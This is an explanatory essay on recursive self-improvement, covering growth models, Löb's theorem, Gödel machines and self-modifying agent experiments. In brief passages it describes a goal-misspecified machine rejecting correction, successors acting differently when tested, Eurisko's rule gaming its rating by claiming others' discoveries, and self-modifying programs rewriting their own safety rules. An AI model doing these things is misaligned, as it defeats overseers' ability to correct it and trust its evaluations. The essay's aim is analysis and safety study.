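Chalmers uses mathematical induction to argue from AI+ to superintelligence. Induction is a way to prove that something is true of every member of an endless series. You prove that it is true of the first member, and that whenever it is true of one member, it is also true of the next. Similarly, if you push the first domino in a row, each one that falls knocks over the next. But if one gap is too wide, the dominoes beyond it stay standing, even though all the earlier ones fell.

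Chalmers's series starts with the first AI+. He claims that each system in the series can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed amount, δ (delta). He treats δ as either a difference or a ratio, and the ratio is easier to work with.

Let D(x) stand for the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence x can create. Set human intelligence at 1, and suppose that the best system people can create has a score of 1.1:

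D(1) = 1.1

Chalmers then assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. The new system is 10% more intelligent than people, so its best design should be at least 10% better than theirs:

D(1.1) ≥ 1.1 × D(1) = 1.21

The same reasoning gives at least 1.331 for the next system, and so on.

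Good's original argument assumed less than this and proved less. If a machine is a better designer than people, it can design something better than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design something better than itself. This reasoning can repeat for as long as more intelligent systems are better designers, but it doesn't determine how much better each new system will be. Each percentage gain could be half the one before, so that the best design of the system at 1.1 has a score of 1.155 instead of 1.21. Each system would still be better than its designer. But if D were 1.1 for every designer, the first AI+ could build only its equal, and the series would end.

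### Two chains with different ends

The table compares a chain in which every generation is 10% better than the last with one in which the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation. Chalmers himself mentions shrinking gains like these as a way the thesis might fail.

| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gain that halves every time |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.100 |
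| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.214 |

Chalmers suggests that superintelligence might require a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. The chain with steady gains passes that level at generation 49. The other chain never gets much beyond 1.21 and makes nearly all of its progress in the first five generations. Each generation is still better than the last, but generation 50 improves on generation 49 by less than one part in a thousand trillion.

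Both are chains of ever better designers, so the reply defeats the charge of paradox in both cases. But one chain leads to something more than a hundred times as capable as people, and the other to something about a fifth more capable. Accepting the reply is not yet a reason to expect the first outcome rather than the second.

McDermott thought that shrinking gains made the argument unsound, because a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out such a series, since each system must beat the last by at least δ. His reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show that real machines would keep improving by δ. That depends on the premise that each system is able to build the next one, which Chalmers accepts that people can question.

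Gains can also shrink without imposing a ceiling. Suppose each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The chain eventually passes every level, but it takes about 620 generations to double its starting level and about 60 billion billion to reach 100 times that level. In practice that is a ceiling too, so how quickly the gains shrink matters as well as whether they shrink.

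Steady growth is also not necessarily an explosion. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The account grows exponentially, but its owner does not suddenly become rich. If each designer built a successor 1% better than itself, the chain would need 463 generations to reach 100 times its starting level. The time this takes depends on the length of each generation.

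These figures assume that intelligence has a scale on which "10% better" means something. Suppose that four successive machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Someone who records the base-10 logarithms of those scores instead will get 0, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.60. The machines are the same, but the gains are steady on the first scale and shrink on the second. Chalmers recognises the problem and asks for a scale that fits ordinary judgements, so that people would call a system at 100 superintelligent.

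### Is the proportionality thesis true?

Chalmers thinks this reply is plausible and perhaps too cautious, because small differences in intelligence between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. On a scale that includes mice, Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, but he designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. A 10% gain in intelligence might therefore lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain much larger than 10%.

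The example shows that better designers can produce far better designs, but it is weaker evidence that the gains will stay as large at each step. Turing and the average person faced the same problems at the same time, whereas each machine in a chain faces the problems that its predecessors couldn't solve. If those problems are harder, a much better designer might make only as much progress as the last one, or less. Turing also built on the work of other mathematicians, so Hall's point about the scientific community applies to him too.

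After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has almost the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to produce the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The capacity of the human brain might also bring diminishing returns. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different. One possible reason is that an engineer can give a program a larger computer, whereas a teacher can't give a pupil a larger brain.

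Chalmers calls the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised the growth assumptions behind it.

The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for long enough. If each generation were at least 4.7% more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations would be enough to reach 100 times human intelligence.

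Chalmers adds that even if the thesis fails and machines soon stop getting more intelligent, they could still get faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as we are above mice. This is a reasonable point about how powerful such machines could be, but it no longer depends on each designer building a more intelligent one.

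### How a chain can stop

There may be no small change that leads to a better design. Engineers compare this to climbing a hill in fog by always stepping upwards. The climber eventually reaches a summit, but there may be a much higher one across the valley. Chalmers thinks this is less likely for designs with many features, because a design is stuck only if no small change to any of them helps. If each of 20 possible changes had an independent 50% chance of helping, the chance that none did would be about one in a million. Real features interact, so the true odds are less favourable.

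He adds that a designer can sometimes see a promising kind of design some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". This answers the problem of low summits well, but it gives up part of the original reply, because a designer that leaps makes more than a slight improvement and has to know in advance roughly where the better design is.

Better designs might also become harder to find. The forum essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight used to look for unknown discoveries. A brighter light helps only if its reach grows faster than the distance to the next discovery. The essay offers little evidence that this distance grows as fast as the reach. One of its challenges, to explain why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, is also outdated because AlphaZero later did so.

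A commenter on the essay adds a reason from computer science. Laying out circuits and managing memory both involve versions of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. As these problems grow, even a very capable designer might need enormous amounts of computation to improve hardware and software. But the commenter also says that the cases engineers meet may be much easier than the worst ones, and that an approximate answer is often good enough.

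A chain can also produce systems that get better at many things, such as translating novels and diagnosing illnesses, without getting better at designing AI. Chalmers deals with this by dropping the word "intelligence" from his argument. He needs only some ability that increases along with the power to create systems with more of it. His example is programming, since better programmers may be able to write programs that are better at programming.

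This version also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but its conclusion is narrower. An explosion in programming would lead to an explosion in science, diplomacy or wisdom only if those abilities rise with programming. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly they are connected. The connection can also be indirect. He doubts that skill at design makes a system happier, but it might make the system better at creating happy systems.

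A missing input can stop a chain even if the designers are good enough. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because energy or some other resource is limited, though he expects foreseeable supplies of energy to last for many generations of AI+. The chain also needs chips, and according to the forum essay, an AI without advanced manufacturing of its own would depend on existing chip makers and a great deal of human work.

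The computer designer Jeff Hawkins thinks the missing input will be experience, because an intelligent machine needs training in each field, and training takes time. The post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011) quotes his objection and replies that a machine could gather experience through very many copies at once and share what they learned. Copies help when the experience can be gathered in parallel, but much less with an experiment that takes a year, because a thousand copies would still have to wait a year for the result.

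Finally, the designers may decide not to continue. Chalmers considers this the most likely obstacle. People could forbid the work, or an AI+ could conclude that a successor would not serve its interests. The forum essay describes a milder form of this choice, in which a rational machine may prefer to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already has if the next improvement would take a lot of resources.

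It is hard to be sure that everyone will make this choice. When Chalmers discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because another country might then build it first. A single AI+ with a strong goal of creating greater AI might be enough to continue the chain, especially if it were the first, because existing AI+ systems might stop a later one.

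### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Chalmers's thesis is about how design quality rises with the designer's intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the same problem as one of investment. He describes a system that uses its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more and better thinking. The "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are how much further improvement the system gets from doing this.

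He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor ever built, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. Each neutron leads to k new neutrons on average. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away unless something keeps supplying neutrons, but if k is above 1, it grows by itself. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction after 28 minutes.

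For a chain of designers, k can stand for how much further improvement each improvement pays for. An initial gain of 1 then leads to a total gain of:

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, the total is 2. If k is 0.9, the total is 10. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The chain with halving gains has a k of 0.5. Its gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%, and compounding raises this to about 21%. The chain with steady gains of 10% has a k of 1.

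Yudkowsky uses the reactor only to make the question clear, not as evidence about AI. He also points out that an AI may look for a way round an obstacle, while uranium bricks will not try to push a control rod back out of the pile.

He then describes what three ranges of k would mean. A k below 1 would mean an "intelligence fizzle". This could happen if each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more work. Suppose the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work, and a system starts with 1,000 units of work. Its gain is 3. Adding that to the original work raises the gain to only 3.0013, and another round raises it by less than a millionth. In such a world, a million copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would.

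If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and no one machine contributes more than a tiny share of the progress. If k is far above 1 and reinvestment is quick, the result is the "intelligence explosion" that Yudkowsky expects.

His main evidence is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains without foresight, and he sees no sign that each new improvement took ten times as long as the last. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to improve themselves as an AI could. Farming, science and computers gave them more food, knowledge and tools, but they could not use these to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He concludes that anyone judging from human history would underestimate how fast a self-improving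 AI would grow.

The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. An AI that can change its own algorithms has a form of investment that people lack. But the first part relies on the record of human evolution, which contains only a few large steps, and Yudkowsky admits that his short version of that record is "incredibly oversimplified". Engineers might also meet diminishing returns when they try to go beyond the human brain, even if natural selection met none in producing it.

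He also expects that a self-improving mind without outside help will either get stuck, as all AI systems had when he wrote, or improve faster and faster. He calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough", and thinks that only a narrow range of minds would make slow, steady progress by themselves. Steady progress by people and AI systems working together wouldn't refute him, because the people are outside help.

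Yudkowsky guesses that an explosion would need an AI much better than a program that optimises code, but much less capable than a von Neumann who could think very fast and work on many problems at once. He argues that if even that von Neumann couldn't build something better than himself, people couldn't either. Yudkowsky's starting point is lower than Good's, since the AI would need to be skilled at computer science but not at every intellectual activity.

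In his scenario, a self-improving AI learns to predict the structure of proteins after it has used up its quickest improvements. But in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that people had designed and trained, largely solved this problem for single proteins. A specific ability that seems to require a long chain of self-improvement may therefore be achievable without one.

### Hanson's objection that broad improvements are rare

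The economist Robin Hanson has debated these questions with Yudkowsky since 2008. Yudkowsky argues that AI will "go FOOM". In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he explains that this means a fast and local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far more intelligent than anything else around.

In a 2011 post, *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson objects that any one theory for improving abilities usually applies to only a narrow range of them, and that "very general and useful theories are quite rare". He admits an exception when something has been holding back many abilities at once, since removing it can improve them all. Otherwise, he thinks minds are like cities, where so many parts depend on one another that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole, and gradual improvement works best.

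Suppose, for illustration, that a mind has 1,000 equally important parts and that one insight makes one part 50% better. The whole mind then improves by only 0.05%. A 10% gain would take 200 such insights, and 50 generations with 10% gains would take 10,000, even if later insights were no harder to find.

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that no single insight has to improve everything. An AI could make dozens or thousands of separate improvements, helped by its speed and the ease of copying it. This is a good answer to the claim that an explosion requires a single master theory, and it fits a long series of slight gains better than a sudden discovery would. But the outcome then depends on how quickly a system can find thousands of narrow improvements, and speed and copying may not help equally with all of them.

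Hanson's objection is stronger against the claim that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. If progress consists of thousands of narrow improvements, many groups will probably find them, and each group can buy or copy what the others have found. Yudkowsky accepts that countries do this. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge from elsewhere. Early humans, by contrast, pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because their useful genes did not spread to chimpanzees.

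The disagreement is partly about which of these cases AI projects will resemble. Yudkowsky expected them to be more like separate species, because their designs would be too different to share and the leading projects would keep their methods secret. He conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements, which was some evidence for Hanson's side. If sharing is common, the designer in the chain is a whole industry rather than one machine, and each generation can still be slightly better than the last.

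Even that version could be very fast. Hanson predicted that if people could run copies of human minds on computers and use them as workers, the world economy would double every one to twelve months, instead of about every fifteen years.

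## How a system can trust a successor it cannot fully predict

A designer that has built a successor still has to decide whether to switch it on. The halting detector described earlier could write a stronger successor by adding an axiom, but it could not prove that the axiom was true. Self-reference makes it much harder to prove that a successor is safe or better, though it does not prevent a system from building a better one.

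A system cannot check a smarter successor by working out in advance what it will do in every situation. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that if a system could predict its smarter successors in detail, "it would already be as smart as them". They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict a mind better than their own.

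Like the narrow sense of "can solve", the principle depends on a time limit. A person could predict every move of a chess program by working through its code by hand, but would finish long after the game was over. In the time available, a designer has to reason about the successor in general terms. For example, AlphaZero's developers could predict that it would beat them without being able to predict its moves.

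General knowledge of this kind is harder to get outside games. MIRI contrasts a military drone, which engineers could verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an AI general that has to run an entire war. The AI general is useful because it comes up with strategies its designers haven't thought of, so they can't check those strategies one by one beforehand.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A designer who can't check every action might still be able to prove that a change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after finding such a proof.

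The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code and whatever its makers know about its environment. They also define a utility function, u, which is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement:

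u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program)

When the proof searcher finds the required proof, the machine transfers control to the new program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the searcher.

Keeping the present program means continuing the search, so any better rewrite that the search would find later counts in favour of waiting. A proof that the system should switch therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. The proof doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of either choice. In one of his examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. An agent can prove that it should leave now without planning every detail of the route.

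"Optimal" here means optimal according to the machine's own axioms and utility function, and the theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. The machine must also ignore any change it can't prove to be an improvement, however good the change is. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who writes that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often improve systems without proving anything. AlphaZero's makers, for example, could train it and see how well it played.

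### Löb's theorem

When a Gödel machine rewrites its proof searcher, a faster searcher is an improvement only if the rewrites it finds sooner are good ones. To prove this in general, the machine would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. The logician Martin Löb showed that a system can prove very little about its own reliability.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can prove the statement "if I can prove P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. With □P standing for "the system can prove P", Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, writes the theorem as:

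□(□P → P) → □P

The derivation uses a self-referential sentence, L, which is equivalent to "if the system can prove L, then P". Logicians can construct L by much the same trick that lets a quine print its own text. Now suppose that the system can prove □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. If I can prove L, I can also prove the equivalent statement, □L → P.
2. If I can prove L, I can also prove □L, by checking the proof of L.
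3. So if I can prove L, I can prove P.
4. By the supposition, if I can prove P, then P is true. So if I can prove L, then P is true.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to L, so I have just proved L.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give P.

The argument works for any P. If P is "0 = 1", a system that could prove "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove even that modest conditional about itself, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem again.

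### Why each generation has to reason with less

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies the theorem to successors. It models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

A hypothetical agent runs a waterworks and takes an action only if it can prove that the water will stay safe to drink. It wants to hand over to a faster successor with the same rule and axioms. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, but it knows that the successor will open a valve only after proving that this is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must also establish that if the axioms prove that opening the valve is safe, then opening it really is safe.

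Löb's theorem blocks that step. The agent can prove the step for a particular valve only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe, in which case it doesn't need to trust the successor's judgement. If it could prove the step for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including adding arsenic to the reservoir. So MIRI warns that the tempting argument "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound" leads to inconsistency.

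The agent can't ignore whether its successor's axioms are consistent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a successor with inconsistent axioms could prove that any action achieves the goal.

An agent can, however, approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let A0 be ordinary arithmetic. Let A1 be A0 plus the assumption that whatever A0 proves is true, and let A2 be A1 plus the same assumption about A1. Three generations then look like this:

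| Generation | Axioms it uses | Strongest successor in the series that it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2 | One that uses A1 |
| 2 | A1 | One that uses A0 |
| 3 | A0 | None |

The halting detector's chain ran in the opposite direction, since each version had one more axiom than the last.

A machine with weaker axioms isn't necessarily less capable. Generation 3 could have a thousand times the computing power of generation 1, and the assumptions it lacks are so abstract that very little engineering depends on them. But each rewrite uses up a level, so the system eventually runs out. Even with a million levels instead of three, a system that rewrote itself once a second would use them up in less than twelve days.

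### Ways round the obstacle, and what they cost

The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that agents don't need such a proof. No agent can justify its whole way of reasoning from first principles, so every agent, human or artificial, must believe without proof that its reasoning is sound. This fairly describes people, who trust arithmetic without a proof that it is consistent.

It is less clear how to build the belief into a machine. If an engineer adds "whatever the old axioms prove is true" as a new axiom, the machine moves from A0 to A1, but it still can't prove that whatever A1 proves is true. If the new axiom also covers the enlarged system, Löb's theorem makes every statement provable. The belief could remain outside the axioms, but the machine would then be acting on something other than proof, and its designers would need another way to tell whether its trust is justified.

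Unjustified trust can go wrong even when every agent in the chain has the right goal. Suppose a machine must eventually press a button but has no deadline. Today's version sees that tomorrow's version has the same goal, trusts it to get the button pressed, and does nothing. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

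Ahrenbach would change the logic instead. Löb's derivation needs the rule in line 2, that if a system can prove something, it can also prove that it can prove it. The corresponding rule for beliefs is that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it. Ahrenbach argues that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if their agents can reason about sentences like L, and proposes two logics with more relaxed rules. These logics give a less complete account of an agent's view of its own beliefs, and a self-improving agent would rely partly on that view to assess a similar successor.

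Another proposal is for the system to assign probabilities to statements about its own reasoning instead of requiring certainty. Zhang and colleagues consider this only a partial workaround.

Real AI systems mostly don't act on formal proofs, so this obstacle may not matter for them. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely ever to rely entirely on proofs, but they considered proof the best formal model available of how to reason about a system without simulating it. A MIRI researcher told reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, that the systems in question need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. The obstacle therefore applies to one very high standard of trust. Self-improvement need not stop, because a system with a lower standard can continue, at some risk.

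### Testing instead of proof

Most people trust a new machine because it has worked so far. AI developers generally do the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, tests its changes instead of proving that they help. A developer can test a successor by running it and observing its actions, without having to predict them or prove anything about its axioms.

A test provides evidence only about cases like the ones in it. If a successor passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of similar tasks. Over a million tasks, that still allows nearly 3,000 failures. The evidence is weaker if the successor's real work differs from the tests, or if it can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently.

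Small risks also add up along a chain. Suppose each decision to approve a successor has an independent 99% chance of being right, and nobody can undo a mistake. The chance that 100 generations in a row are all sound is only 37%. Raising that to 99% would require each decision to be right 99.99% of the time. Real chains may do better, because a later generation can sometimes find and repair an old fault.

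Searching through many candidates also gives useless changes more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes to itself, only one of which is an improvement, and a useless change has a 1% chance of passing the test. About 10 useless changes will pass along with the good one, so a change that passes has only about a one in eleven chance of being an improvement. A second, independent test would remove nearly all the useless changes that passed, but repeating the same test on the same examples might not remove any.

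Inherited errors are most dangerous in the part of the system that evaluates successors. A good test will catch a successor that is worse at arithmetic, but if a successor takes over the testing and is slightly too lenient, it may approve an even more lenient one, and each generation will pass the previous generation's tests. Zhang and colleagues describe a related fault within single models, where flawed reflection reinforces a wrong belief instead of correcting it. More encouragingly, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* proves that checking its own reasoning improves a model's results if the checker's errors stay within certain bounds. That work concerns reasoning steps in small models, but a chain of successors plausibly needs similar bounds, which would have to hold in every generation.

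Proof can also pass errors on to later versions. If an axiom about the environment is false, a Gödel machine may prove that a harmful change is good, and every later version can inherit the axiom. A badly written goal can persist too, because Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. A machine with the wrong goal would therefore usually reject the correction. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that an agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but that any proof about the world rests on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. A proof ensures that its conclusion follows from those assumptions, but testing can reveal that one of them is false.

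### A small checker for an untrusted designer

Proof is becoming a more practical way to control specific changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a proposer suggests changes to a system, along with evidence for them, and a gate checks the evidence. The proposer can be an untrusted language model, because only the gate has to be reliable. The gate can be much simpler than the proposer, since checking a formal proof is far easier than finding one.

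Amin built a version using the proof checker Lean and an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The interpreter can change its own rules, but only if Lean accepts a proof that the change preserves what the original interpreter already did. For example, one accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) becomes 2 × 3 × 4, or 24, while 1 + 2 still equals 3. The check rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The check's own standards can also change, but only if the change passes another check one level up.

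This arrangement avoids the Löbian obstacle because the system never has to prove that Lean is sound. People decided to trust Lean, much as *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* recommends. It also satisfies the Vingean principle, since nobody has to predict what the proposer will suggest.

A proof guarantees only what someone has stated precisely. Lean can check a claim such as "old programs still give the same results", but nobody knows how to write a comparable statement for "this model is a better scientist" or "this model will treat people well". So developers still have to rely on tests and judgement for the changes that matter most.

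### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues think that self-improving systems also need a particular kind of self-knowledge. They define introspection as a program's ability to simulate its own code for a limited number of steps, T. Their self-improving program takes its own code, e, and produces a new version, e′:

e′ = M(V(f(e)))

Here f simulates the code for up to T steps, V evaluates the result and M modifies the code. The step limit ensures that the simulation finishes. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system needs only approximate trust in a successor over the same T steps. This is a much weaker guarantee, since a successor that goes wrong at step T + 1 could still pass.

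Such programs provably exist, and one of them can turn itself into any other program through a series of working versions. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. The program tries every possible string of symbols until it reaches the code of the desired program, then installs that code. At a billion strings a second, trying every string of up to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would take roughly 80 trillion years. The theorem shows that the program can eventually change any part of its code, but it gives no reason to expect improvement.

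The paper draws a sensible safety lesson from the theorem. A program that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite any safety rule in that code, so firm limits have to be somewhere the program can't edit. The theorem shows only that some path leads to the rule's removal. A program with a strict evaluator might never take that path, but it would be unwise to depend on that.

Another theorem shows that if a program can make any chosen edit to any part of itself without being given its own code, it must contain a description of itself and a way to read that description. Both assumptions are much stricter than anything in AI development. A laboratory can give a model the code that trained it, and a model can help train a better one without being able to edit every part of itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that recursive self-improvement needs introspection.

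If V checks proofs and M searches for them, the program makes exactly the same rewrites as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It has the same guarantee of optimality, which depends on the same unproved assumption that the axioms are consistent.

The threshold is a conjecture. Its formal version holds that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this introspective structure. The informal version adds that systems below some critical level of self-knowledge accumulate errors and stall, while above that level each round brings a real gain. The paper gives no measure of that level and leaves open whether the change would be sudden or gradual. It also acknowledges that the right structure doesn't guarantee better performance.

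A short program that simulates itself for ten steps, approves any result and adds a meaningless symbol to its code has the structure the theorems require, but it will never get better at anything. If there is a level of self-knowledge that makes improvement last, it must involve much more than that structure.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models know themselves better than an outside observer could. Among the experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign of this advantage. The review also notes that models which revise their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds. Poor self-knowledge could explain this, but so could a lack of reliable feedback, because models also struggle to correct their reasoning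 without an external signal of whether an answer is right. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some systems better information about their own workings and giving all of them the same feedback.

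## Experiments in which AI systems modify themselves

Programs that modify themselves are older than language models. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new ones. AM rediscovered the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture. But it could not add new rules, and the ones it had suited sets better than numbers, so its ideas got worse as it moved away from the concepts it started with.

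Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could rewrite its rules as well. It stored them in the same form as its other concepts, so a rule for changing concepts could also change other rules, or itself. In 1981 Eurisko helped Lenat win a national tournament of the war game Traveller with an unusual fleet. Lenat weeded out bad ideas, and credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to the program. Eurisko also rated its rules by the value of what they discovered, and one rule got a high rating by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries.

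Both programs stalled. Lenat later concluded that AM had benefited from its programming language, Lisp, in which a small random change to a short definition often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. Longer definitions didn't have this advantage. Hall describes the problem as a limit on search. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that a change could involve, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500, so a larger program has to try far more changes to find a good one. Language models have eased this problem because they have learned from human code which changes are likely to make sense.

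### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used a language model to propose the changes, and tests instead of proofs to judge them. The first agent consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeated five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
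2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The system produced 80 new agents in about two weeks. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and the best solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Because the archive branches, the best agent had fewer than 80 generations of ancestors. Two of those ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements could not have reached the best agent by this route.

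Most of the new features would be familiar to a programmer. Later agents could view selected lines instead of a whole file, and could try a task several times and pick the best attempt. These features also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one.

The harness improved itself, but the language model's weights never changed, which limited how far the harness could improve. People also chose the first agent, the tests and the rules for the archive. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes this as a division of labour in which people take the design from zero to one and the AI takes it from one to many.

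### Better at coding or better at improving?

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is also better at improving agents, because editing its own code is a programming task. The scores are not direct evidence of this second ability. To test the assumption, they ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. Its scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. According to figures Li and colleagues collected, this version reached 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system, so it achieved nearly two thirds of the gain even though the agent making the changes never improved. Removing the archive reduced the score more. A version that always built on the latest working agent reached only 23%.

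About 51% of the agents that the full system produced could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the original agent made every change. This suggests that later agents were less likely than the original to make changes that broke this ability.

It is still hard to tell how much better they were as designers, because the designer and the code it works on change together. If any designer could add 10 points to program A and 80 points to program B, a designer working on B would look eight times as good as an equally good one working on A. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend the comparison described earlier, between old and new designers with the same starting point and budget, and call it a swap test. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly says that a successor shows a recursive gain if it can make a comparable further improvement with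 less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources.

Few researchers have run a swap test with equal budgets. The audit covers 114 studies that appeared by October 2026. In 26 of them, the researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving and claim that it became a better improver, but only four of these include the test.

An agent may score well and still produce weak descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one response, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole branch of descendants instead of its own score.

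### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a hand-written procedure to turn test records into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both itself and the task agent. The language models, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

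In five runs of 100 rounds each, hyperagents learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. The median score rose from 0 to 0.710 for paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 for robotics. The first agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of that gain came only from learning to format them correctly.

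The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, so that it could no longer improve itself, and gave it 50 attempts to build a better task agent. At first they moved both parts of the hyperagent together, and the audit by Chen and colleagues therefore did not count the experiment as a swap test. The November 2026 version of the paper answers this objection by moving each part separately:

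| What the researchers took from earlier runs | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

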